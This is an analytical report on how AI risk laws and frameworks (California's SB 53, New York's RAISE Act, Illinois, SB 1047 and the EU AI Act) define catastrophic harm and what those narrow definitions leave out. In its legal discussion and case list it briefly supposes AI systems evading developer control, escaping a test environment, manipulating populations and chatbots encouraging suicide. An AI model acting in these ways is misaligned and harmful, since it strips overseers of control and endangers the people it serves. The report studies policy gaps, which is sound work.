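# How narrow harm definitions leave catastrophic outcomes out of AI risk assessments

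## What a harm definition decides in an AI risk assessment

An AI risk assessment is an attempt to work out what harm an AI system could do, how serious the harm would be and how likely it is. Developers usually carry one out before they release a model, and outside evaluators sometimes add their own. Every assessment depends on a harm definition, which determines which outcomes count as harm and therefore need assessing. Some harm definitions are in statutes, such as California's SB 53 (2025), a law on the most capable AI models, and New York's similar RAISE Act. AI companies write others into their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will manage dangerous models. The choice of what to measure in a test suite also implies a harm definition.

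Many of these definitions are narrow and may cover only harm that causes more than a certain number of deaths or involves particular weapons or crimes. An outcome can be catastrophic in the ordinary sense and still fall outside the definition, in which case nobody has a duty under the law or framework to look for it.

### Harm, hazard, risk and severity

Most of the vocabulary comes from safety engineering. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft technical standards, defines harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that writers on AI often blur these terms. In its example, a language model that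 produces biased text is a hazard, and an assessor can determine the risk only by estimating how badly the text could hurt people and how often.

Engineers often multiply probability by severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills 2,000 people has the same expected toll, two deaths, as an accident certain to kill two people. Other formulas include more factors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company framework whose formula includes speed of onset, so a gradual hazard scores lower than a sudden one, other things being equal.

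Severity is the size of the damage. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposed method for assessing AI risk, uses a broad definition of severity that covers negative impacts on individuals, organisations, the nation or society. There is no agreed threshold for catastrophic severity. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example, while SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

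Small changes in wording can change what counts as harm. The 1999 edition of the ISO/IEC guide referred to "physical injury", which the 2014 edition shortened to "injury". Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, keeps the older text in its 2013 entry for *harm*. Under that text, a manufacturer could argue that psychological injury lay outside the definition, and removing "physical" weakened that argument. Neither edition covers a loss of rights as such. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* includes violations of human rights and disruption of critical infrastructure in its definition of an AI incident. If an AI system wrongly stripped thousands of people of the vote, that would be harm under the OECD's definition, but under the ISO/IEC definition it would be harm only if it also damaged somebody's health or property, or the environment.

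A harm taxonomy is an organised list of harm types that people use to decide what to look for. Some taxonomies sort by subject, with headings such as misinformation or malicious use. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts by cause instead. It separates misuse by people from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and from systemic risks, which emerge when AI becomes part of larger social and economic systems.

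### From the definition to the incident report

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Strictly, an assessment covers only identification, analysis and evaluation, and safeguards belong to risk management more broadly. An organisation defines harm during planning, when it decides which kinds of impact to emphasise, and that choice affects every later stage.

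The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, shows how the choice of risks to assess shapes each later step. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. To assess whether a model could help someone with a biological weapon, for example, the developer writes scenarios of how it could do so, then runs evaluations aimed at that risk. These may include red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and uplift studies, which measure how much the model improves what people can do. The developer compares the resulting risk estimate with a tier it fixed in advance, adds safeguards if the estimate is too high, and tracks incidents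 after release.

If a developer never identifies an outcome as a risk of the relevant kind, the outcome gets no scenario and no evaluation targets it. Without an estimate, the developer has nothing to compare with a tier and no reason to add a safeguard. If the outcome later occurs, staff may have no category under which to report it. The Code reduces this problem considerably by telling developers to look for other systemic risks beyond the four, but those risks must first qualify as systemic.

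California's SB 53 has the same effect through cross-reference. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" governs the thresholds that large developers must describe, the mitigations they apply and the assessments they summarise in public. The term also appears in two of the four kinds of incident that developers must report, so a condition that narrows the definition narrows all of these duties.

Assessors can choose tests to match a legal list of risks. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) collects 19 public benchmarks and groups them under the Code's four mandatory risks. Because the legal headings are broad and benchmarks measure specific behaviours, the paper links each benchmark to a harm and each harm to one of the four headings. This is a sensible way to make scattered results usable by a regulator, but the dashboard has no place for an outcome outside the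 four headings, however the models would behave if tested for it.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that developers often would not run tests that a harm definition leaves out. The researchers scored 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, looking for evaluations of seven social impacts, such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. Coverage was sparse, and reporting on environmental impact fell markedly after the third quarter of 2023. Developers had reported it before, so a lack of methods cannot explain the fall. In one of ten interviews held to put the scores in context, a developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Ten interviews is a small number, and the study concerns social harms, so it bears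 only indirectly on catastrophes, but it makes it a good deal more plausible that developers will skip tests they are not required to run.

An assessment also depends on which risks people already have in mind. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) extracted 2,863 distinct risks from model cards, the descriptions that developers publish alongside their models. They compared these with risks proposed by researchers and incidents reported in the press. Developers concentrated on technical problems such as bias, while researchers focused on governance and effects on society. Both groups gave little attention to fraud and manipulation, which were common among the incidents. The comparison cannot show whose list is best, because incident databases also have gaps. Ziosi and colleagues note that these databases favour events that attract public attention, so a harm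 that builds up over years without a newsworthy moment would rarely appear in them.

Thresholds further limit which harms an assessment covers. US aviation regulators say that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of model performance that trigger safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues observe that these thresholds work poorly for risks that model performance alone does not reveal. A company has to name a dangerous capability to set one, and some harms are not tied to a specific capability.

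A definition with a severity threshold also changes the order of the work. In ordinary safety engineering, the assessor identifies a hazard first and then estimates its severity. If harm counts only above a certain number of deaths, the assessor has to judge a hazard's severity before deciding whether to analyse it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, raise this problem for goal misspecification, which means giving an AI system the wrong objective. Engineers already recognise it as a hazard. They ask whether it becomes a hazardous event only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who decides.

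### Two ways to miss a catastrophe

Sometimes an assessor runs the right test but it fails to detect the danger. One reason Ziosi and colleagues list is that evaluators may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will, and so underestimate what it can do. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, which Computer Weekly quotes, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world risk.

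In other cases nobody runs a test, because the outcome lay outside the harm definition. A developer could perfect its evaluations for biological weapons and cyberattacks and learn nothing about a harm that its framework never mentions. Critics can examine and dispute the method and result of a flawed test, but an omitted test usually leaves no record unless the drafters say what they left out. *Astra* (2026), a taxonomy of AI risks for India, is unusually open about its exclusions, so readers can dispute them. It excludes existential and catastrophic risks as speculative in India's current circumstances, and it also excludes the erosion of human thinking skills over decades.

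Narrow definitions can produce the second failure, in which nobody runs the test, but they do not always do so. A harm definition limits only the duties attached to it, and another regulator or a university group may examine what it omits. Reuel and colleagues found that third parties reported social impacts in far more detail than developers did, with average scores of 2.64 and 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 3. But third parties could not fill every gap, because only developers hold some of the data.

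### Why each added condition can only shrink the set

Most harm definitions are conjunctions. They consist of several scope conditions, and an outcome must meet the first condition and the second and all the rest in order to count. Write C₁ for the set of outcomes that meet the first condition, C₂ for the set that meet the second, and so on. The definition then covers the intersection

C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ.

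Adding a condition Cₙ₊₁ intersects this set with the set of outcomes that meet Cₙ₊₁, so it cannot add any outcomes. The set stays the same if every outcome already covered also meets the new condition, and otherwise it shrinks.

A harm definition that requires several conditions can exclude many more catastrophic outcomes than any one of the conditions does. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 catastrophic outcomes and that each of three conditions admits 60 of them. If all three admit the same 60, the definition covers 60. If the conditions are statistically independent, about 22 outcomes meet all three (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216). If the 40 outcomes that each condition excludes are mostly different, the definition may cover none, even though drafters could defend each condition as generous.

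Drafters can widen a condition by adding alternatives with "or", as SB 53 does by accepting either harm to people or financial damage. But an outcome that fails a different condition still falls outside the definition.

The EU's rules combine a list of four mandatory systemic risks with a three-part test for any others. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the test, which requires a risk to meet all three conditions: it must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on a model. The four mandatory risks are always included, so they do not have to pass this test.

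Drafters add conditions to harm definitions partly for legal certainty. A company that faces penalties needs to know in advance what it must assess, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that poorly specified categories lead to misclassification. Drafters also want to limit costs, since realistic evaluations can need many qualified participants and a lot of computing power. Finally, conditions keep attention on the worst outcomes, which Feakins and colleagues note is why some work on AI safety leaves out lesser harms, such as those from flattering chatbots.

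How narrow the focus should be is still disputed. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) records considerable tension in the negotiations over the EU Code between those who wanted to concentrate on extreme risks and those who wanted to give other risks equal attention. The final list of four risks makes almost no reference to fundamental rights. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field of AI safety should include every effort to reduce harm from AI and judge each on its merits. That is easier to accept for a research field than for a statute, where misjudging the boundary can lead to a fine.

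### Five cases

Whether a condition excludes too much depends on what it excludes, and that is easiest to see with particular outcomes in view:

- An AI system that runs a power grid makes an honest error, with no attacker involved, and blacks out a whole region.
- One medical model makes thousands of separate errors, each of which kills a single patient.
- A model escapes from its test environment and injures nobody.
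- Ten firms automate their operations, and the combined effect is a harm that no one firm's automation would have caused.
- People slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over what they used to do.

The slow loss of influence, which researchers call gradual disempowerment, is the most contested of these. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines two prominent accounts of it and concludes that omissions in this kind of scenario make its forecasts rather unlikely. This is an argument about probability, which assessors estimate during risk analysis, and they analyze only the outcomes that the harm definition includes.

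## How laws define catastrophic AI harm

California, New York and Illinois now define catastrophic AI risk in almost the same words. California enacted the wording in SB 53 in 2025, and the other two states adopted it in 2026. In most respects, this definition is narrower than those in earlier bills. The European Union's definition has no minimum number of deaths and no list of crimes, but developers have considerable influence over what it covers.

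### California's definition, condition by condition

SB 53, which the State of California enacted on September 29, 2025, applies to frontier models. These are general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A risk from such a model is a "catastrophic risk" only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The risk is "foreseeable and material".
- The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of the model will "materially contribute" to the harm.
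- The harm kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or costs more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property.
- The harm arises from "a single incident".
- In that incident the model gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or, with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.
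- No exclusion applies.

Write F for foreseeable and material risks, M for material contribution, P and D for the harms to people and to property, S for single incidents, W, C and E for the weapons, crime and evasion items, and X for the exclusions. The definition then covers

F ∩ M ∩ (P ∪ D) ∩ S ∩ (W ∪ C ∪ E), minus X.

Only the two brackets offer alternatives.

Suppose a frontier model gives expert-level help to someone making a nerve agent, and one release of the agent kills 60 people. If the developer could have foreseen this, it had a catastrophic risk to assess. It would not have had one if the release had killed 45 people and seriously injured nobody else, if the same instructions had been on a public website in a similar form, or if the model had been trained with computing power just below the legal threshold.

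SB 53 defines "property" to include intangible property, but it does not define "foreseeable", "material", "serious injury" or "single incident". Developers have to interpret those words themselves until a court or the legislature settles them. Foreseeability matters most because SB 53 makes the likelihood of a harm part of the definition of catastrophic risk, whereas earlier bills defined a harm and then required developers to guard against an unreasonable risk of it. A developer that considers a harm unforeseeable has therefore also decided that it is not a catastrophic risk, and has no duty to assess it. This is a little circular, since one purpose of an assessment is to find dangers that nobody had foreseen.

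The contribution condition is easier to meet, because a model can contribute materially to a harm without being its only or main cause.

The three kinds of conduct have different requirements. The weapons item covers helping a human attacker, but the item on cyberattacks and crimes applies only when a model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gang used a model to write malicious code and then attacked a hospital network itself, the deaths would probably fall outside the definition. The item on evading control requires neither a weapon nor a crime, so it is the main way a malfunction could meet the definition.

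The Act makes four exclusions. The first covers information that a model outputs if the public could already get it in much the same form without using a foundation model, which is the Act's term for a general-purpose model. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government. If a federal agency lawfully used a frontier model in a military operation and the model killed hundreds of bystanders, the deaths would not count. The third covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, but only if the model did not materially contribute. This exclusion changes little, because the definition already requires a material contribution. The fourth is that a loss in the value of equity does not count as property damage. If a model set off a stock market crash that cut the value of shares by a trillion dollars, that loss would not count toward the $1 billion threshold.

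The definition also affects who can safely raise an alarm. SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill as amended that September. The employee must reasonably believe either that the developer has broken the Act's disclosure rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk". Someone who warned the attorney general about a severe harm outside the definition would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations, but an AI system can be dangerous even if nobody has broken a law. The Act also forbids a developer to mislead the public about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its own safety framework, but not about other harms.

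### SB 1047 and its catch-all

California's legislature had passed a broader bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), to give the bill its full title, used the term "critical harm". A harm qualified if a covered model caused or materially enabled it and it belonged to one of four categories:

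- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
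- "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

The last item is a residual category for serious harms that fit none of the listed ones. It is based on how severe a harm is, regardless of its cause. A regional blackout that an AI system caused by accident, with no crime or attacker involved, could have qualified if enough people died. A slow loss of human influence would have been harder to fit, because the category was limited to public safety and security.

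SB 1047 did not require the harm to come from a single incident either. It referred to "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks", so damage from several linked attacks could count together. The bill also left "mass casualties" undefined, so regulators and courts had some discretion in interpreting the term, but developers had no numerical threshold to follow.

That uncertainty would have mattered because the consequences were heavy. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to the Assembly committee's later analysis, penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first offence, and 30% after that. In the comments on *Guide to SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, readers argued about how far officials could stretch the bill. One imagined a governor pressing the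 attorney general to shut down a chatbot over its political posts, but thought the case would fail in court because the bill was specific about weapons, mass casualties and $500 million of damage. That argument is reassuring about the first three categories of harm, but it omits the fourth, the one an ambitious official would use.

In the passages of the veto message that the committee quotes, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might prove as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Neither objection is about the catch-all, but SB 53 dropped it and kept a threshold based on computing power. The legislature conceded in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that this may need further legislation.

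In spring 2024, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded, SB 1047 used the term "hazardous capability" and counted a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". This directly tested marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools make possible. The final bill replaced the comparison with the words "caused or materially enabled" and a separate exclusion for information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A developer would no longer have had to estimate how much harder an attack would be without its model, except where the danger came from information.

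### New York's first RAISE Act

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, passed the state legislature in June 2025. It used "critical harm", a term California had abandoned, and defined it as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property. A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to cause or materially enable the harm. The harm also had to come about either through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it.

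New York's definition dropped SB 1047's residual category and doubled its financial threshold. It also dropped the separate item on critical infrastructure, so a cyberattack counted only if it met the test for crimes. This excluded most attacks in which a model merely gave instructions to a human. However, the definition added no single-incident rule and did not exclude publicly available information.

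Under the Act's causation rule, harm that a human inflicted with a model's help counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the human's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm through different design, security or safety measures. Most weapons cases would have had to pass this test, since a person usually carries out the attack.

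An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill covered harm from a developer's "creation" of a model as well as from its use, storage or release, and it applied to models acting with "limited" human intervention. The version that passed omitted "creation" and required "no meaningful" intervention. The second change matters more, because a person who glances at an AI agent's work once a day provides limited intervention, but a developer could argue that this is also meaningful, which would exclude the agent's conduct.

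Like SB 1047, the first version of the RAISE Act barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

### What changed in SB 53 between July and September 2025

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk narrowed over the summer of 2025. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, the bill then defined catastrophic risk as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" involving a dangerous capability. The bill counted four capabilities as dangerous: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction; conducting or assisting in a cyberattack; committing extortion, theft or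 a "serious or violent felony" with limited human intervention; and evading control.

By September the legislature had made one clear change in the direction of breadth, lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50. Nearly everything else became narrower:

- The words "scheme, or course of conduct" disappeared and left "a single incident". A long fraud that takes $10 million from each of 200 companies fits easily within a scheme, but it is doubtful whether it is one incident.
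- Assisting in a cyberattack no longer counted. The model had to carry out the attack itself, without meaningful human oversight.
- "Limited human intervention" became "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", the same tightening that New York had made.
- "Serious or violent felony", which in California includes arson and kidnapping, became murder and assault.
- The exclusions for public information, lawful federal activity and loss of equity value appeared.

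The committee wrote in its September analysis that amendments had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Two trade groups still opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and others wanted further changes. The committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments had been printed only the week before.

There was also a principled argument for the list of three kinds of conduct. A working group that Newsom appointed after the veto recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reasoned that each item on the list once required expert knowledge. For example, a search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model can combine that information and guide the person through making a pathogen.

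This explains fairly well why the list contains weapons and cyberattacks. It does not explain why the list no longer includes assistance with a cyberattack, since helping an unskilled attacker is the kind of added risk the committee described. It also does not justify leaving out every other harm. The same analysis describes systemic risks from the widespread use of AI, including labour market disruption and flaws in a few dominant models that could make whole sectors fail. A search engine does not create those risks on anything like the same scale, so they too are marginal risks of AI. They appear in the committee's background discussion but not in the definition.

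SB 53's exclusion for public information came from SB 1047, but the drafters reworded it in ways that widen it in one respect and narrow it in others. SB 1047 excluded information only if an ordinary person could reasonably access it. SB 53 doesn't mention an ordinary person, so an obscure technical paper may be enough to trigger the exclusion. But SB 53 requires the public version to be in a "substantially similar form", so the exclusion arguably doesn't cover a usable protocol that a model assembles from scattered facts. It also doesn't cover information available only from another foundation model. Under SB 1047, a developer could have pointed to a smaller model, below the bill's size threshold, that gave the same answer.

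The drafters lightened developers' duties as they narrowed the definition. SB 53 does not ban the release of dangerous models. It requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, which the committee called a "very light-touch approach". Lighter duties might have been expected to come with a broader definition, because a developer that misjudges the scope of a disclosure law publishes too little, which is a far smaller problem than releasing a forbidden product. The usual argument for narrow definitions, that companies facing penalties need certainty, is therefore weaker for SB 53 than for SB 1047, though it still has some force because a developer can be fined up to $1 million for a violation.

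### New York and Illinois adopt California's wording

New York amended the RAISE Act in March 2026 by repealing and replacing its text. The new version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, applies from January 1, 2027, and repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including all four exclusions.

The change partly expanded New York's definition. The threshold fell from 100 people to 51, evading control became a separate way to meet the definition, and harm from developing a model counted again. The state also dropped its special rule on intervening humans, which had been an obstacle in cases where a person uses a model to build a weapon. But it added a single-incident rule and replaced a general category of crimes with a short list. A model that recklessly destroyed a dam while acting alone would have met the old test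 for crimes. Under the new test, its conduct has to amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft, unless it was a cyberattack or the model had evaded control. New York also stopped covering certain smaller models trained on the output of larger ones and removed the ban on deployment.

Illinois followed within months, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same conditions and exclusions as SB 53. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the bill sent to the governor, calls the definition "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers do not have to publish a framework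 until a year later.

Unlike the other two states, Illinois also requires an annual independent audit. Auditors could find that a developer's practices differ greatly from its published framework, but they are unlikely to find that the framework overlooks a type of catastrophe, because they check compliance with requirements that concern catastrophic risk as the Act defines it.

With three large states in agreement, developers have little reason to prepare separate assessments for the rest of the country. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a de facto national standard. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), another law firm's note from that July, makes the same point and adds that the states did this "even without federal action". Each of the three states allows its officials to accept compliance with a federal standard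 in place of some or all of its own rules, provided that the standard is intended to assess, detect or mitigate "the catastrophic risk". A federal law that addresses different harms might not qualify, so the state definition could continue to shape what developers do after Congress acts.

The three states differ in how easily they could correct the definition. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the terms that decide which models and developers the Act covers, which do not include "catastrophic risk". In New York, the office that administers the RAISE Act must publish an annual report from 2028 that includes any recommended updates to any part of the Act. Illinois has a similar provision from 2029. If experience shows that "a single incident" excludes too much, officials in New York and Illinois could say so in these reports, but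 in California someone would have to raise the problem outside the required annual recommendations.

### The EU's definitions

The EU's AI Act (2024) contains no equivalent of the American thresholds. Under Article 3(65)'s three-part test for systemic risk, described earlier, the required impact on the EU market can result from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

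The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers much that SB 53 leaves out. The damage can build up over many events, result from an honest error, or consist of lost rights without any deaths. The definition's main limit is that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If a cheap and fairly ordinary model could do the same damage once enough people used it, a developer can argue that the risk is not systemic, however many people it affects.

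Article 3(49) of the AI Act separately defines a "serious incident", with a much lower threshold that a single death meets. The definition covers any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU therefore uses different definitions for what developers must assess in advance and what they must report afterwards, while California's reporting rules rely partly on its definition of catastrophic risk.

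The EU rules also cover more models. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the EU regulator can also consider other criteria, such as whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. The table compares the main texts.

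| | SB 1047 (2024) | RAISE Act, 2025 text | SB 53, amended RAISE Act and Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Systemic risk |
| Harm to people | "Mass casualties", with no number | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | No minimum |
| Financial damage | At least $500 million | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion, not counting lost equity value | No minimum |
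| Single-incident rule | No | No | Yes | No |
| How the harm must arise | Weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Weapons; crimes of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Weapons; unsupervised cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft; evading control | Any way specific to high-impact capabilities |
| Human role in crimes | Limited oversight | No meaningful intervention | No meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision | Not a condition |
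| Residual category | Yes | No | No | The definition is open-ended |
| Public information excluded | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | Repealed and replaced | In force in California; New York and Illinois from January 1, 2027 | In force |

### What the EU Code of Practice requires developers to assess

The AI Act requires developers to assess systemic risks but gives little detail on how to find them. The Code of Practice adds that detail for the companies that sign it by specifying four risks and requiring a search for others.

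Three of the Code's four risks resemble the items in SB 53, but they have no casualty threshold and are defined more broadly. The cyber offence risk includes enabling people to carry out large-scale, sophisticated attacks, so it covers the assistance that California removed in the summer of 2025. The loss-of-control risk is that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The fourth risk, harmful manipulation, has no counterpart in the American laws. It covers the use of a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

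A developer first lists other risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. An appendix to the Code gives examples, including major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, harm to public mental health, threats to democratic processes, loss of economic security and concentration of power. The developer then decides which risks are systemic by considering the nature of each one, including how fast it could develop, whether it could cascade and how hard it would be to reverse. The systemic risks go through the same scenarios, tests and tiers as the four specified risks.

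The developer makes that decision itself, at least at first. If the combined automation of ten firms caused a harm that no single firm's would have, a developer would have reason to list it under economic security or society as a whole. It could then conclude that the harm depends on how businesses use AI in general, not on its own model's high-impact capabilities, and assess it no further. The Code sets no minimum number of additional risks, so a developer can search for them, find none that qualify and still comply.

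SB 53 does not even require the search, so a company in California can leave the ten firms out of its assessment without considering them. In the EU, a signatory has to send the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, a report that describes how it identifies risks, and the office can ask why a risk is missing.

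## Casualty thresholds and the single-incident rule

SB 53's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, apply to a single incident. The thresholds and the single-incident rule exclude different outcomes, so lowering the thresholds does little to offset the rule.

### Harm below the line counts as zero

A severity threshold works as a step function. If an incident kills or seriously injures n people, the definition in effect gives it the value

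s(n) = 0 if n ≤ 50, and s(n) = 1 if n > 50.

An incident with 50 deaths counts the same as one with none. Above the threshold, 51 deaths and five million deaths both score 1. Deaths and serious injuries have equal weight, so seriously injuring 51 people meets the threshold but killing 50 does not.

The law applies the property and casualty thresholds separately and does not combine them. If a model acting alone carried out a cyberattack that killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million of equipment, the attack would reach 90% of each threshold but would not count under either.

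Before releasing a model, a developer cannot know how many people a failure would kill. It might estimate that a failure would probably kill 40 people but could kill 70, and would then have to decide whether the risk of more than 50 deaths is "material". A slightly lower estimate could remove the duty to assess the failure at all. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) warns that thresholds can tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. As one remedy, it suggests splitting a scenario into stages and giving each stage to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one person might estimate how much a model helps an attacker acquire a pathogen and another how much it helps the attacker release it, so that neither controls the final figure.

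The thresholds in their paper pair a severity with a likelihood, for example a maximum yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. SB 53 puts a number only on severity. A developer that finds a one-in-a-thousand chance of 60 deaths has to judge for itself whether that chance is high enough to count.

### How 100 became 50

In July 2025, the bill's casualty threshold was 100. The San Francisco Public Press reported that Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan questioned it at a committee hearing with Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author. After saying that they were both Jewish and believed every life is sacred, Bauer-Kahan said, "I don't know where you'd get a hundred? That seems like a lot." A September 5 amendment reduced the threshold to 50.

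Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the paper that officials had to make AI companies understand the consequences of large-scale events, and said, "We had to pick a number." Wiener could not recall many details of the late amendments, and his staff said they could not answer questions about the reasons for them. The figure of 50 seems to have been negotiated, and no one has described a calculation behind it.

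Between July and September, the bill's casualty threshold halved while its financial threshold stayed at $1 billion. If both thresholds are supposed to mark the point at which harm becomes catastrophic, the bill in effect equated one person killed or seriously injured with $10 million of damage in July and $20 million by September. Legislators probably didn't mean to double that amount.

Regulators of older industries have not agreed on numbers either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted yearly likelihood of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the regulator.

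### Two dangerous models

Suppose Model A has a 1% chance each year of causing one event that kills 60 people. Model B gives medical advice, and its separate errors kill 2,000 patients a year, one at a time. Assume both models meet every other condition in the definition.

Model A's expected toll is 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 deaths a year. Model B's is 2,000, more than 3,000 times as many, yet only Model A's developer has a catastrophic risk to assess.

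The obvious response is to lower the number, but that has no effect on Model B:

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths in a single incident | Counts | Does not count |
| More than 10 deaths in a single incident | Counts | Does not count |
| More than one death in a single incident | Counts | Does not count |
| More than 50 deaths in a year from one model | Counts | Counts |

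The legislature could cover Model B by dropping the single-incident rule and keeping the threshold at 50 deaths, which Model B would pass within ten days. If it kept the rule, it would have to lower the threshold to a single death to cover Model B, and every fatal accident would then count as a catastrophe.

Even if the single-incident rule were repealed, Model B's medical errors would still fall outside the actual law's definition, because honest errors do not involve a weapon, a listed crime or an escape from control.

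Separate deaths linked to AI were already a concern when the legislature debated the bill. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the hearing on September 11, records Assembly member Diane Dixon asking Wiener for the worst scenario. Wiener named weapons and attacks on the banking system and electric grid, then brought up chatbots that had encouraged children to kill themselves. He said such a death was "catastrophic for that family" but "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill". The bill's wording almost certainly excludes it, unless a court treats dozens of suicides in different homes as one incident.

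### When one flaw acts in many places

SB 53 does not define "single incident". If a developer sent a faulty update to 400 hospitals one evening and the resulting wrong doses killed 60 patients by morning, most people would call that one incident. But if the same fault killed 60 patients over a year, a lawyer could plausibly describe the result as 60 incidents, even though the mistake and the death toll would be the same.

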